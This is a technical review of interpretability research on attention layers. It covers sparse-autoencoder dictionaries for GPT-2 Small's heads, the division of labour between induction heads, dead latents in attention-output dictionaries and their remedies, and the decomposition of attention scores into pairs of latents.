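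| In a text about pets | "dog", "pet", "canine" and similar | Over 90%, for activations above 2 | Words about pets |

The shares in the table apply only to strong activations. Weaker ones are less clear-cut in all three cases.

The "board" latent had the most thorough tests. Besides reading the 68 cases that it seemed to miss, which was a matter of judgement, the researchers tested two other explanations of what it responds to:

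- **The latent might respond to induction in general.** On random repeated tokens, it activated only where induction predicted "board".
- **It might activate whenever the model expects "board".** The model confidently expects "board" after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but the latent stayed inactive. When the researchers mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence, it activated.

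The latent also affects the model's predictions as expected. Removing it raised the loss, and 82% of the increase came from places where "board" was the next token.

To see how common such latents are, Kissane and colleagues looked at the 586 latents that rely mainly on the same head. For each one, they sampled 200 texts containing the token it promotes most. They then checked whether the latent was inactive before the token's first appearance and active where induction would predict the token again. Of the 586 latents, 450 (77%) passed this test more than 60% of the time, compared with 3 (0.6%) of 500 latents that rely little on that head. The test is crude, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless the head specialises in induction.

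GPT-2 Small has further families of latents, several of which match heads that earlier researchers had identified without SAEs. Latents that predict the next item in a sequence, such as "17" after "16", rely heavily on head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9, both counted from 0), a known successor head. Latents that make the model less likely to repeat an earlier token rely most on head 10.7, already known for this behaviour.

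More surprisingly, one latent predicts "half" in phrases such as "two and a half". This requires the model to combine several conditions, which the researchers would have expected an MLP to do.

### Do most heads have several jobs?

Kissane and colleagues used their dictionaries to survey all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. For each head, one of the researchers inspected the ten latents with the largest share of their weight on that head and judged whether they had a common theme.

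| Judgement of the ten latents | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Clearly two groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

Fourteen heads may each do only one job, including head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, and head 8.1, which copies prepositions from earlier in the text. The researchers concluded that about 90% of heads do at least two jobs.

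The survey found that more than 90% of heads seem to have several roles, and it describes many of those roles. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) wrongly cites this result as a failure to interpret those heads.

Kissane and colleagues regard 90% as a lower bound on the share of heads with more than one job, because one unrelated latent shows that a head has a second job, but ten related latents don't prove that it has only one. If one in ten of a head's latents belonged to a second job, a random sample of ten would miss it 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). The top ten are chosen by rank, so they could miss a less prominent job even more often.

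The figure could also be too high. Whether latents are "related" depends on how broadly you define a job. All ten latents for head 5.10 track the context of a passage, but the annotator classed the head as mixed because some of the contexts were unrelated. For some heads, such as 1.8, even the top latents have very little weight on the head, so they are poor evidence of what it does.

Faults in the dictionaries could also make a head with one job look mixed. Raters could interpret only about 80% of latents in GPT-2 Small. If each of a single-purpose head's ten latents had an independent 20% chance of being uninterpretable, all ten would look related in 11% of such heads, and 57% would have one or two exceptions. The survey found 14 heads with no exceptions, so you would expect about 74 with one or two, but it found 8. Uninterpretable latents therefore don't seem to explain most of the mixed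 heads.

If the 8 heads with minor exceptions count as single-purpose, the share with several jobs falls from 90% to 85%. The claim that most heads have several jobs is fairly safe, but the exact percentage depends on one person's judgements about 1,440 latents.

The researchers checked one of the mixed heads, 10.2, without using an SAE. Its top latents had suggested two unrelated jobs: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and predicting the string of characters at the end of a web address. The researchers wrote synthetic prompts for each task and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

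This is good evidence that head 10.2 does both jobs, but it is only one of the 130 heads that the survey classed as having more than one job. The survey's findings also matched earlier work on several types of head, even though the annotator mostly didn't know which heads others had studied. But the survey missed one of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6.

### Why does layer 5 have two induction heads?

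Language models often have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5 alone, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues compared the top latents for each head and noticed that those for 5.1 tended to activate only when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text.

Suppose a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", where each letter stands for a token. The matching prefix is two tokens long, and induction predicts "C". If the later text is "X B", only one token matches. The researchers guessed that head 5.1 specialises in long prefixes and that one matching token is enough for head 5.5.

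They tested this by measuring each head's induction score, its average attention to the token that induction predicts will come next. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's score rose from below 0.3 with a one-token prefix to above 0.7 with longer ones. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with a one-token prefix.

The researchers then took examples of long-prefix induction from ordinary text and replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one, changing "A B" to "X B". Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

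Two more checks supported this. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct prediction rose sharply once the prefix was longer than one token, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant. In a random sample of ordinary text, when the heads attended strongly to a token, head 5.1 was mostly performing long-prefix induction and head 5.5 was mostly matching a single token.

This is probably the best-supported finding from the attention dictionaries, because none of the four tests uses an SAE and they cover both artificial and natural text. It explains why two particular heads aren't redundant, but not why GPT-2 Small has so many induction heads. The model has others in layers 6 and 7, which the researchers didn't compare in the same way.

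### How does the model keep track of the repeated name?

The sentences about John and Mary come from the indirect-object task, in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers usually measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". A 2022 analysis of GPT-2 Small by Kevin Wang and colleagues found that several groups of heads solve the task in three steps:

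1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence.
3. Name-mover heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence. The information from step 2 steers them away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

The heads pass on two signals about the repeated name, one for its identity and one for its position. Wang and colleagues didn't work out exactly what the positional signal represents. It may record whether the repeated name was the first or second name in the sentence. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still describes it that way.

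Kissane and colleagues used their layer 5 dictionary to look for the positional signal. At the second "John", they set one latent at a time to zero and measured the effect on the logit difference. Hundreds of latents were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when zeroed. All three seemed to respond to repeated tokens that had earlier come just before or just after the word "and". The researchers found similar latents in layers 3 and 6, and proposed that the positional signal depends only on which side of "and" the repeated name first appeared.

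They tested this without the SAE by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered prompt. The results are on a scale where 100% is the original logit difference and 0% is the logit difference when those outputs are set to zero.

| Change to the prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start, and extra text before the repeated name | 93% |
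| "and" becomes "plus" | 68% |
| "and" becomes "with" | 47% |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | 43% |
| "and" becomes a comma | 35% |
| "and" becomes "besides" | 33% |
| "and" becomes "including" | 29% |

The first change alters almost the whole prompt but keeps the repeated name on the same side of "and". It shows that the signal doesn't depend much on the name's distance from the start of the text or the distance between its two mentions. But it can't rule out the first-or-second explanation, because the repeated name also keeps its place in the order of names.

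The other rows are evidence against that explanation, because replacing "and" removes between a third and more than two-thirds of the logit difference even though the names stay in the same order. A prompt with an extra name before the pair, such as "Anna was tired, so John and Mary went to the store", would distinguish between the two explanations more directly.

The results also suggest that the signal isn't only about "and". The signal for which name is repeated remains when "and" changes, but it probably accounts for little of what is left, since the model kept 93% even with new names. The heads more likely respond in part to other words that can join two names. That would fit with "plus" doing best and with the layer 3 latent responding to "or" as well as "and".

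Kissane and colleagues couldn't trace the whole process this way, because their dictionaries aren't accurate enough on this task in layers 7 to 11, which contain the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.

### How do SAE latents compare with supervised ones?

SAEs learn features without supervision. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses the indirect-object task to compare them with dictionaries made by researchers who already know which features matter.

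They described every prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name (IO), the subject's name (S) and which of the two comes first (Pos). The supervised feature for a value is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. For "Mary" as the indirect object, this is

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

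Each activation is then approximately the overall average plus three features:

$$a \approx \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

To change "Mary" to "Anna" inside the model, you subtract the first name's feature and add the second's.

Makelov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each site within a head, such as its queries or its output, rather than one for a whole layer like the SAEs discussed so far. They trained some SAEs only on activations from the task's prompts and others on activations from general web text.

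The model could do the task with reconstructions from the task-trained SAEs, but not with those from the general SAEs. This seems to conflict with the finding that layer-wide SAEs trained on general text work well for layers 5 and 6. However, Makelov and colleagues replaced whole groups of heads at once and didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively.

The harder test was to edit one attribute by removing one latent and adding another. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next token as it did with the activation from a prompt that had the new value. To catch edits that overwrote the whole activation, the researchers also measured how much of the original each edit removed.

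Standard ReLU SAEs performed much worse than the supervised features, even when trained on the task. Gated SAEs were competitive and TopK SAEs even more so, particularly when the researchers chose the latents that worked best for each edit rather than those whose meaning matched the attribute.

The gated and TopK SAEs were trained only on task prompts, and the best TopK SAEs had three active latents per activation, the same number as the supervised dictionary. The result therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose SAE gives the same control as supervised features. In a separate experiment on a small model trained on children's stories, TopK SAEs trained on the model's general training data performed worse than supervised features, even with edits that changed up to eight latents. That experiment used a different task and the residual stream, so it isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests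 that a better SAE design isn't enough by itself.

Makelov and colleagues also found two ways in which an SAE can misrepresent what a head uses, both in the queries of head 10.0, a name mover:

- **Splitting one feature into many.** Pos has only two values, but the SAEs often spread it over ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear meaning in common. The split was more consistent across random seeds and datasets than chance would predict, so overfitting isn't the whole explanation.
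- **Missing the smaller of two features.** These queries represent both names, and both affect the output. At the best settings, the SAEs had a reasonably accurate latent for 85% of the indirect-object names but only 10% of the subject names. The supervised features for indirect objects are slightly larger. When the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found more of the subject names.

An attribute can therefore matter to a head without having a clear latent of its own. The three latents that led to the "and" hypothesis may have been a favourable case. Every prompt in the comparison joins the two names with "and", so Pos is consistent with either explanation of the positional signal, and the comparison doesn't test the hypothesis.

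### Do the findings hold in larger models?

No one appears to have repeated the SAE-based survey of every head, or the test of the "and" signal, in a larger model. More recent work often still uses GPT-2 Small. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) trains a separate SAE on each of the model's heads and tests whether simple rules can predict when latents are active. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to study why the model gets about 20% of indirect-object prompts wrong.

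There is some evidence that these families of latents exist in other models. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained sparse replacements for attention layers, in which thousands of small units each write a single direction. In Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small, they found units for induction, moving names, continuing sequences and suppressing copies. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found units for arithmetic and others that track a topic, such as the presidency, through a passage. The topic units resemble the high-level context latents. But the method isn't an SAE on head outputs, and it doesn't show how many functions each of Llama's original heads performs.

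*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) surveys all 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B, using a method that doesn't involve SAEs. The model's strongest induction head ranks third by how much its behaviour deviates from what the method predicts on average. As the paper points out, Gemma has no catalogue of known circuits to compare the results with, whereas researchers had already identified many of GPT-2 Small's heads.

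The difference between the two induction heads is the finding best supported by evidence from other models. Kissane and colleagues saw signs of both kinds of head in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the same model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, without using SAEs.

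One experiment used sequences of random tokens in which the same token has different successors in different contexts. For example, "c" is followed by "a" in the chunk "b c a" but by "b" in the chunk "c b a". A head that attends equally to everything that followed "c" would not favor the correct successor. Some induction heads, mostly in later layers, attended to the successor from the matching context, while others in earlier layers did not.

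The same was true of a more natural text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco and then points back to the Alamo. One of the later heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco" after the word "San", while an early head attended about equally to both cities.

Saanum and colleagues also found where one of the later heads, an induction head, gets its information about context. When they removed a head in the layer before it, the induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the right one. They reproduced their results in four other models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

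This supports the broader idea that some induction heads use more context than others. It doesn't directly replicate the result for heads 5.1 and 5.5, because the task doesn't test whether a head attends to a successor only when a second token also matches. The Qwen heads that ignore context are also in earlier layers than those that use it, whereas GPT-2 Small has one of each in the same layer.

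## Why do attention-output dictionaries have so many dead latents?

More than half of the latents in an SAE trained on attention outputs after $W_O$ can end up dead, meaning they never activate over 10 million tokens. The most likely explanation is that attention outputs vary along far fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so many latents start out pointing in directions where the outputs vary little. Junxuan Wang and colleagues argue this in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B.

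### How many dimensions does each site use?

Effective rank measures how evenly activations spread over the available dimensions. Wang and colleagues subtract the average activation, stack the vectors from many tokens into a matrix and find its singular values $\sigma_k$. Each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of their shares:

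$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

For two equal singular values, both shares are 0.5 and the effective rank is 2. For singular values of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is about 0.56, and the effective rank is about 1.75. The ordinary rank is 2 in both cases because it doesn't measure how much the activations vary in each direction.

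Attention outputs typically have an effective rank of around 60% of their dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank of attention outputs is about 2,523 out of 4,096. Five separate samples of 10 million tokens gave almost the same result.

The researchers also tested how many dimensions the model needs by keeping only the strongest directions at one site and measuring the loss recovered. In the same layer, recovering 99% of the loss took 39.1% of the dimensions for the attention output, 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream.

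Attention outputs need fewer dimensions than the residual stream to recover 99% of the loss, even though this metric favours the residual stream. The remaining 1% is a smaller rise in loss for attention outputs than for the residual stream, so attention outputs are held to a stricter standard.

The main comparison covers GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B on SlimPajama, a mostly English mixture of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. Other tests use additional models, a Chinese dataset, and code and papers separately. The table gives effective ranks for the middle layers in some of these tests, with the share of the full width in brackets.

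| Model | Text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Mixed | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M | Mixed | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | Mixed | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
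| Qwen3-8B | Code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, but the residual stream's is even lower in Qwen3-4B and in Qwen3-8B on code. Massive activations may be part of the reason, since a single direction with most of the variance greatly lowers the effective rank. Wang and colleagues excluded vectors of extreme length, but their cutoff may not have removed all the massive activations.

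### How does $W_O$ reduce the effective rank?

The low rank could come from the joined head outputs $z_{\text{cat}}$, from $W_O$, or from both. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues looked at how much the attention output varies along a direction $e$ of length 1. If $v = W_O^\top e$ and $\hat{v}$ is the same vector rescaled to length 1, then

$$\text{Var}(e \cdot W_O\, z_{\text{cat}}) = \lVert v \rVert^2 \; \text{Var}(\hat{v} \cdot z_{\text{cat}})$$

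The factor $\lVert v \rVert^2$ measures how much $W_O$ amplifies or shrinks variation in that direction, and the variance on the right measures how much variation the heads supply. Variation in the output mostly follows variation in $z_{\text{cat}}$ along the strongest directions, but among the weakest it drops mainly because of $W_O$.

This happens because different heads write to overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two heads that each output one number, and the two numbers vary independently and by the same amount. Then $z_{\text{cat}}$ has an effective rank of 2. If $W_O$ maps the two numbers to perpendicular directions, the attention output also has an effective rank of 2. If the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the output's singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1, and its effective rank falls to 1.75. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads with 128 entries each, so they could fill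 all 4,096 dimensions evenly only if their output directions didn't overlap.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) first attributed the low rank of attention outputs to $W_O$, in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*. In the later conference version, Wang and colleagues attribute it to overlap between the heads' output subspaces. The two explanations are compatible because $W_O$ determines which directions each head can write to.

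### Would dictionaries before and after $W_O$ find the same features?

$W_O$ shrinks some directions much more than others, which is good reason to doubt Kissane and colleagues' expectation that SAEs trained before and after it learn the same features. Suppose two features are equally strong in $z_{\text{cat}}$, and $W_O$ leaves one ten times shorter than the other. An SAE trained on $z_{\text{cat}}$ incurs the same squared error for missing either feature. After $W_O$, missing the shorter one adds only a hundredth as much squared error as missing the longer one, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to learn it.

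The two dictionaries should therefore agree best on features that $W_O$ passes on strongly. In two SAEs trained after $W_O$, Wang and colleagues found that every live latent had a cosine similarity below 0.15 with the "dead subspace", the directions in which the attention output hardly varies. They suggest that any features there are too weak to learn, or that only small parts of features lie there. An SAE trained before $W_O$ might still learn such features, but they would describe information that the heads gather but barely pass on.

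Nobody has tested this directly by comparing matched dictionaries from the two sites. Such a comparison could also show whether SAEs trained before $W_O$ have fewer dead latents, as the low-rank explanation predicts. Existing SAEs can't settle the question because Llama Scope's attention SAEs were all trained after $W_O$, and Kissane and colleagues periodically reinitialised rarely active latents in most of theirs, which would hide the problem.

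### Dead latents in Llama Scope

Wang and colleagues counted the dead latents in Llama Scope's SAEs at all three sites in every layer, using the versions with 32,768 latents and about 50 active per token. SAEs trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. Counts were high for the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers, all of which have a low effective rank. The high counts in those two MLP layers suggest that the problem comes from low rank and not from some other property of attention.

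He et al., who trained these SAEs, left out the usual loss term for reviving dead latents because they considered dead latents "rarely an issue". They published activation frequencies only for three residual-stream SAEs, so those frequencies didn't show the problem in attention.

Wang and colleagues trained new SAEs with different widths and L0 values to check that the pattern didn't depend on one set of training choices. The table shows the share of dead latents at a width of 32,768.

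| Layer and site | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, attention | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

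At layer 7 with an L0 of 32, the attention SAE has about 3,200 live latents and the residual-stream SAE has about 30,600, so comparing sites at equal width can be very misleading. Widening the dictionary is an inefficient way to get more live latents. At layer 15 with an L0 of 64, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents added about 12,000 live latents and 37,000 dead ones.

Effective rank doesn't explain everything in the table. With an L0 of 32, the residual-stream SAE at layer 15 has 46% dead latents, although the effective rank there is almost the same as at layers 7 and 23. With an L0 of 128, attention has more dead latents at layer 23 than at layer 15, although its effective rank is higher at layer 23.

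Sparsity matters too, since attention-output dictionaries have fewer dead latents at every layer as L0 rises. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, also found more dead latents at low L0, even with a loss term to revive them. Those latents activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive.

### Starting latents in the active subspace

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called active subspace initialisation, which changes only the SAE's starting weights:

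1. Collect a sample of activations and subtract their average.
2. Find the directions in which they vary most, and keep the top 768 of the 4,096. These directions span the active subspace.
3. Give each latent a random decoder direction, then project it onto the active subspace by removing everything that lies outside.
4. Copy the decoder directions into the encoder, so that each latent detects the same direction it writes.
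5. Train the SAE as usual. Latents can leave the subspace if that reduces the loss.

On average, a random direction has only 19% of its squared length (768/4,096) in the active subspace, and the projection raises this to 100%. The choice of subspace matters, because projecting onto a random one made the SAE worse on every measure. The exact number of directions matters less, since anything from 256 to 2,048 worked well.

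The table compares this method with a standard TopK SAE and with one that uses a loss term to revive dead latents. All three were trained on the attention output of layer 15, with 32,768 latents and 50 active per token.

| Measure | Standard | Revival loss | Active subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | 16,144 | 55 | 4 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Delta loss | 0.0084 | 0.0080 | 0.0078 |

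The new method nearly eliminates dead latents, but although almost half the dictionary is no longer dead, delta loss falls by only about 6%. Even the standard SAE, with half its latents dead, did little harm to the model's predictions. Its delta loss is about a twentieth of the 0.162 for Llama Scope's wider residual-stream SAE at the same layer, which is hard to reconcile with Llama Scope's ranking of sites.

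The additional live latents seem about as interpretable as the others. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each SAE, 31 from the new method and 30 from the standard one scored at least 4 out of 5. That sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

At one million latents, 87% were dead with standard training. Active subspace initialisation alone still left many dead, more than the revival loss did, although it gave better reconstructions. To bring the share of dead latents below 1%, Wang and colleagues also had to change the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.

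Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps a running average of past gradients for each weight. When a latent activates after a long inactive period, this average is outdated and can cause an update so large that the latent becomes inactive again. SparseAdam avoids this by updating the weights and their averages only when the latent receives a gradient.

The remedy has other limits:

- **It doesn't always beat the revival loss on dead latents.** At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, it left 5,308 dead, compared with 98 for the revival loss and 25,836 for standard training. Wang and colleagues suggest that 768 directions may be a poor fit for this layer's lower effective rank. Reconstruction was still slightly better than with the revival loss.
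- **It fails if many latents are active early in training.** The latents then drift out of the active subspace before L0 comes down. Llama Scope's own recipe starts with a high L0, so the new initialisation alone would probably not have fixed its attention SAEs.
- **It helps little where the effective rank is already high.** On the residual stream after layer 15, the gains were minimal.

The same idea also reduced dead units in low-rank sparse attention, which replaces an attention layer with many small units.

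### Does low rank cause latents to die?

Wang and colleagues found that low rank correlates strongly with dead latents, but they do not establish the cause. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) proposes the most detailed explanation. In a TopK SAE, a latent survives only if it is sometimes among the $k$ most active. If a few directions carry nearly all the variance, the latents aligned with them take those $k$ places on almost every token.

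Simon and colleagues tested this by changing the activations, which gives better evidence of a cause than a correlation between sites. In Evo 1, a model of DNA, 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance in one middle layer. After the researchers subtracted the average activation, 73% of latents were dead before training began. As they gradually evened out the variance across directions, the share of dead latents fell to zero.

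It is unclear whether this also explains the dead latents in attention SAEs. Simon and colleagues studied only residual-stream activations, and the problem was substantial only where the effective rank was below about 2% of the width. The effective rank of attention outputs is around 60% of the width, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Simon and colleagues square the singular values, which lowers the effective rank. For singular values of 3 and 1, squaring lowers it from 1.75 to 1.38.

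They also identify a separate cause of dead latents. If the average activation is large compared with the variation around it, a latent that points away from the average receives a negative input on every token and never activates. Effective rank can't detect this because its calculation begins by subtracting the average. Wang and colleagues started their SAEs with all biases at zero, so nothing cancelled the average at first.

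The success of active subspace initialisation doesn't rule out a large average as a cause of dead latents, because the part of the average outside the subspace wouldn't affect latents inside it. But Simon and colleagues trained residual-stream SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, so a large average may not be a problem for attention outputs either. Researchers could test this by subtracting the average before training an attention SAE and counting how many latents still die.

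## Can a dictionary explain where attention looks?

A dictionary trained on attention outputs can't show why a head attended to one token instead of another, because direct feature attribution treats the attention weights as fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues accepted the same limitation when they traced transcoder latents through attention heads.

An explanation that omits why a model attends to a particular token sometimes misses the whole computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, note that their earlier tracing method, which froze attention, could only link the prediction to "Sally" features on the first "Sally", without explaining why the model attended to that token. The same problem arises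 with multiple-choice questions, where the model picks an answer largely by picking which option to attend to.

### Do heads and features match one to one?

An attention feature here means a rule for which tokens to connect, together with the information that moves between them. The attention superposition hypothesis is that a layer has more of these features than heads, so a feature may span several heads and share them with other features. This would make attention harder to explain than if each head had only one function.

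Attention heads with several functions seem to be the norm in GPT-2 Small, and they also exist in larger models. In their paper on *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviours. It attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from one line break to the previous one. The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs.

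A head can do several jobs without superposition, though, because it can write to many directions and keep the jobs separate. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues don't know whether this head keeps its jobs separate.

The evidence that one feature can span several heads is less direct:

- **Units in a sparse replacement layer.** Zhengfu He and colleagues measured how many of Pythia-160M's original heads it takes to account for 90% of each unit in their replacement layers. About half the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two and a quarter needed three or more. (Their main text says that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which matches only the last group.)
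- **Restricting features to one head.** Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (2025), found that a dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error if each feature could use only one head. Some gain from mixing heads is unsurprising, since it gives each feature more freedom, but the single-head features were also harder to interpret.
- **Removing part of a query matrix.** Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer model into simple parts. One part of a query matrix and one part of a key matrix together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect.

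Luger and colleagues still say they have no confirmed example, in a real large language model, of a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The result from Braun and colleagues, published a day later, probably doesn't qualify, because their model is small and one of the heads involved already looks like an ordinary previous-token head. The result does show that heads can share a computation, so explanations of one head at a time are incomplete.

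### Splitting an attention score into pairs of latents

The most direct way to explain attention is to split a head's score for two tokens into contributions from pairs of latents, one on each token. For a head with $d_{\text{head}}$ entries, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

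Here $W_Q x_i$ is the query, computed at the position that is looking, and $W_K x_j$ is the key, computed at the position it might look at. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in $x_i$ if you hold $x_j$ fixed, and the other way round. Now use a residual-stream SAE to write each $x$ as a sum of latents, a bias $b$ and a reconstruction error $\varepsilon$:

$$x = b + \sum_m f_m(x)\, d_m + \varepsilon$$

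Substituting this on both sides and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\, S_{mn} + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon, \qquad S_{mn} = \frac{d_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_n}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

$S_{mn}$ is computed from the weights alone. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the bias terms in full. Applying the formula takes some care because the model normalises $x$ first, and many models also rotate queries and keys by position, which makes $S_{mn}$ depend on the distance between the tokens.

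Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", and a head at the second "Mary" scores the token "Sue". In this invented example, two latents are active on each of these two tokens. Their activations are in brackets. Each cell shows the product of $S_{mn}$ and one activation from each token.

| Latent on the second "Mary" | Latent on "Sue": token after "Mary" (4) | Latent on "Sue": name of an aunt or uncle (1) |
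|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 3 × 4 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 1 × 0.4 = 1.2 |

The contributions add up to a score of 5.3. The head turns scores into attention weights with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials over all positions. If the only other token scores 3.3, "Sue" gets 88% of the attention. Without the 4.0 from the top-left pair, it would get 12%.

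Kamath and colleagues saw the same two kinds of match in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a similar text, and found no strong contributions from the other two combinations. They also found many other pairs, so an explanation with only two matches is greatly simplified.

Splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of query and key latents isn't new. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) did this for a model trained to play the board game Othello, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined the method with transcoders. Kissane and colleagues applied it to a name-mover head in GPT-2 Small, using attention-output latents on the query side and residual-stream latents on the key side. A handful of pairs explained the scores they studied. The query latents marked repeated names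 before or after "and", and the main key latents marked names that follow "and".

### What do the pairs explain?

Pairs of latents can explain cases where the information a head moves matters less than whether it attends at all. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. The features for plausible and discordant statements both received strong input from fairly generic features on "banana", so this input didn't explain why the answers differed.

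One group of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Pairs of "yellow" and "banana" features raise the attention scores of the first group and lower those of the second, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the query inputs of these heads, attention shifted and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

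In the "Sally" example, the researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of a selected 3–10% of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This result is better evidence than the attribution alone because it shows that the prediction depends on the match.

The method has three main costs:

- **It needs accurate dictionaries at many layers.** Kamath and colleagues used residual-stream SAEs at every layer, because dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs let errors build up from layer to layer. The drawback is that their links through MLPs are no longer linear. Even so, reconstruction errors kept them from tracing how the model first recognises the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.
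- **It explains scores, not weights.** A token can gain attention because a rival's score falls. The researchers can calculate the pairs for every rival, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.
- **It produces a huge number of pairs.** With 10,000 latents on each side, there are 100 million possible pairs for every head.

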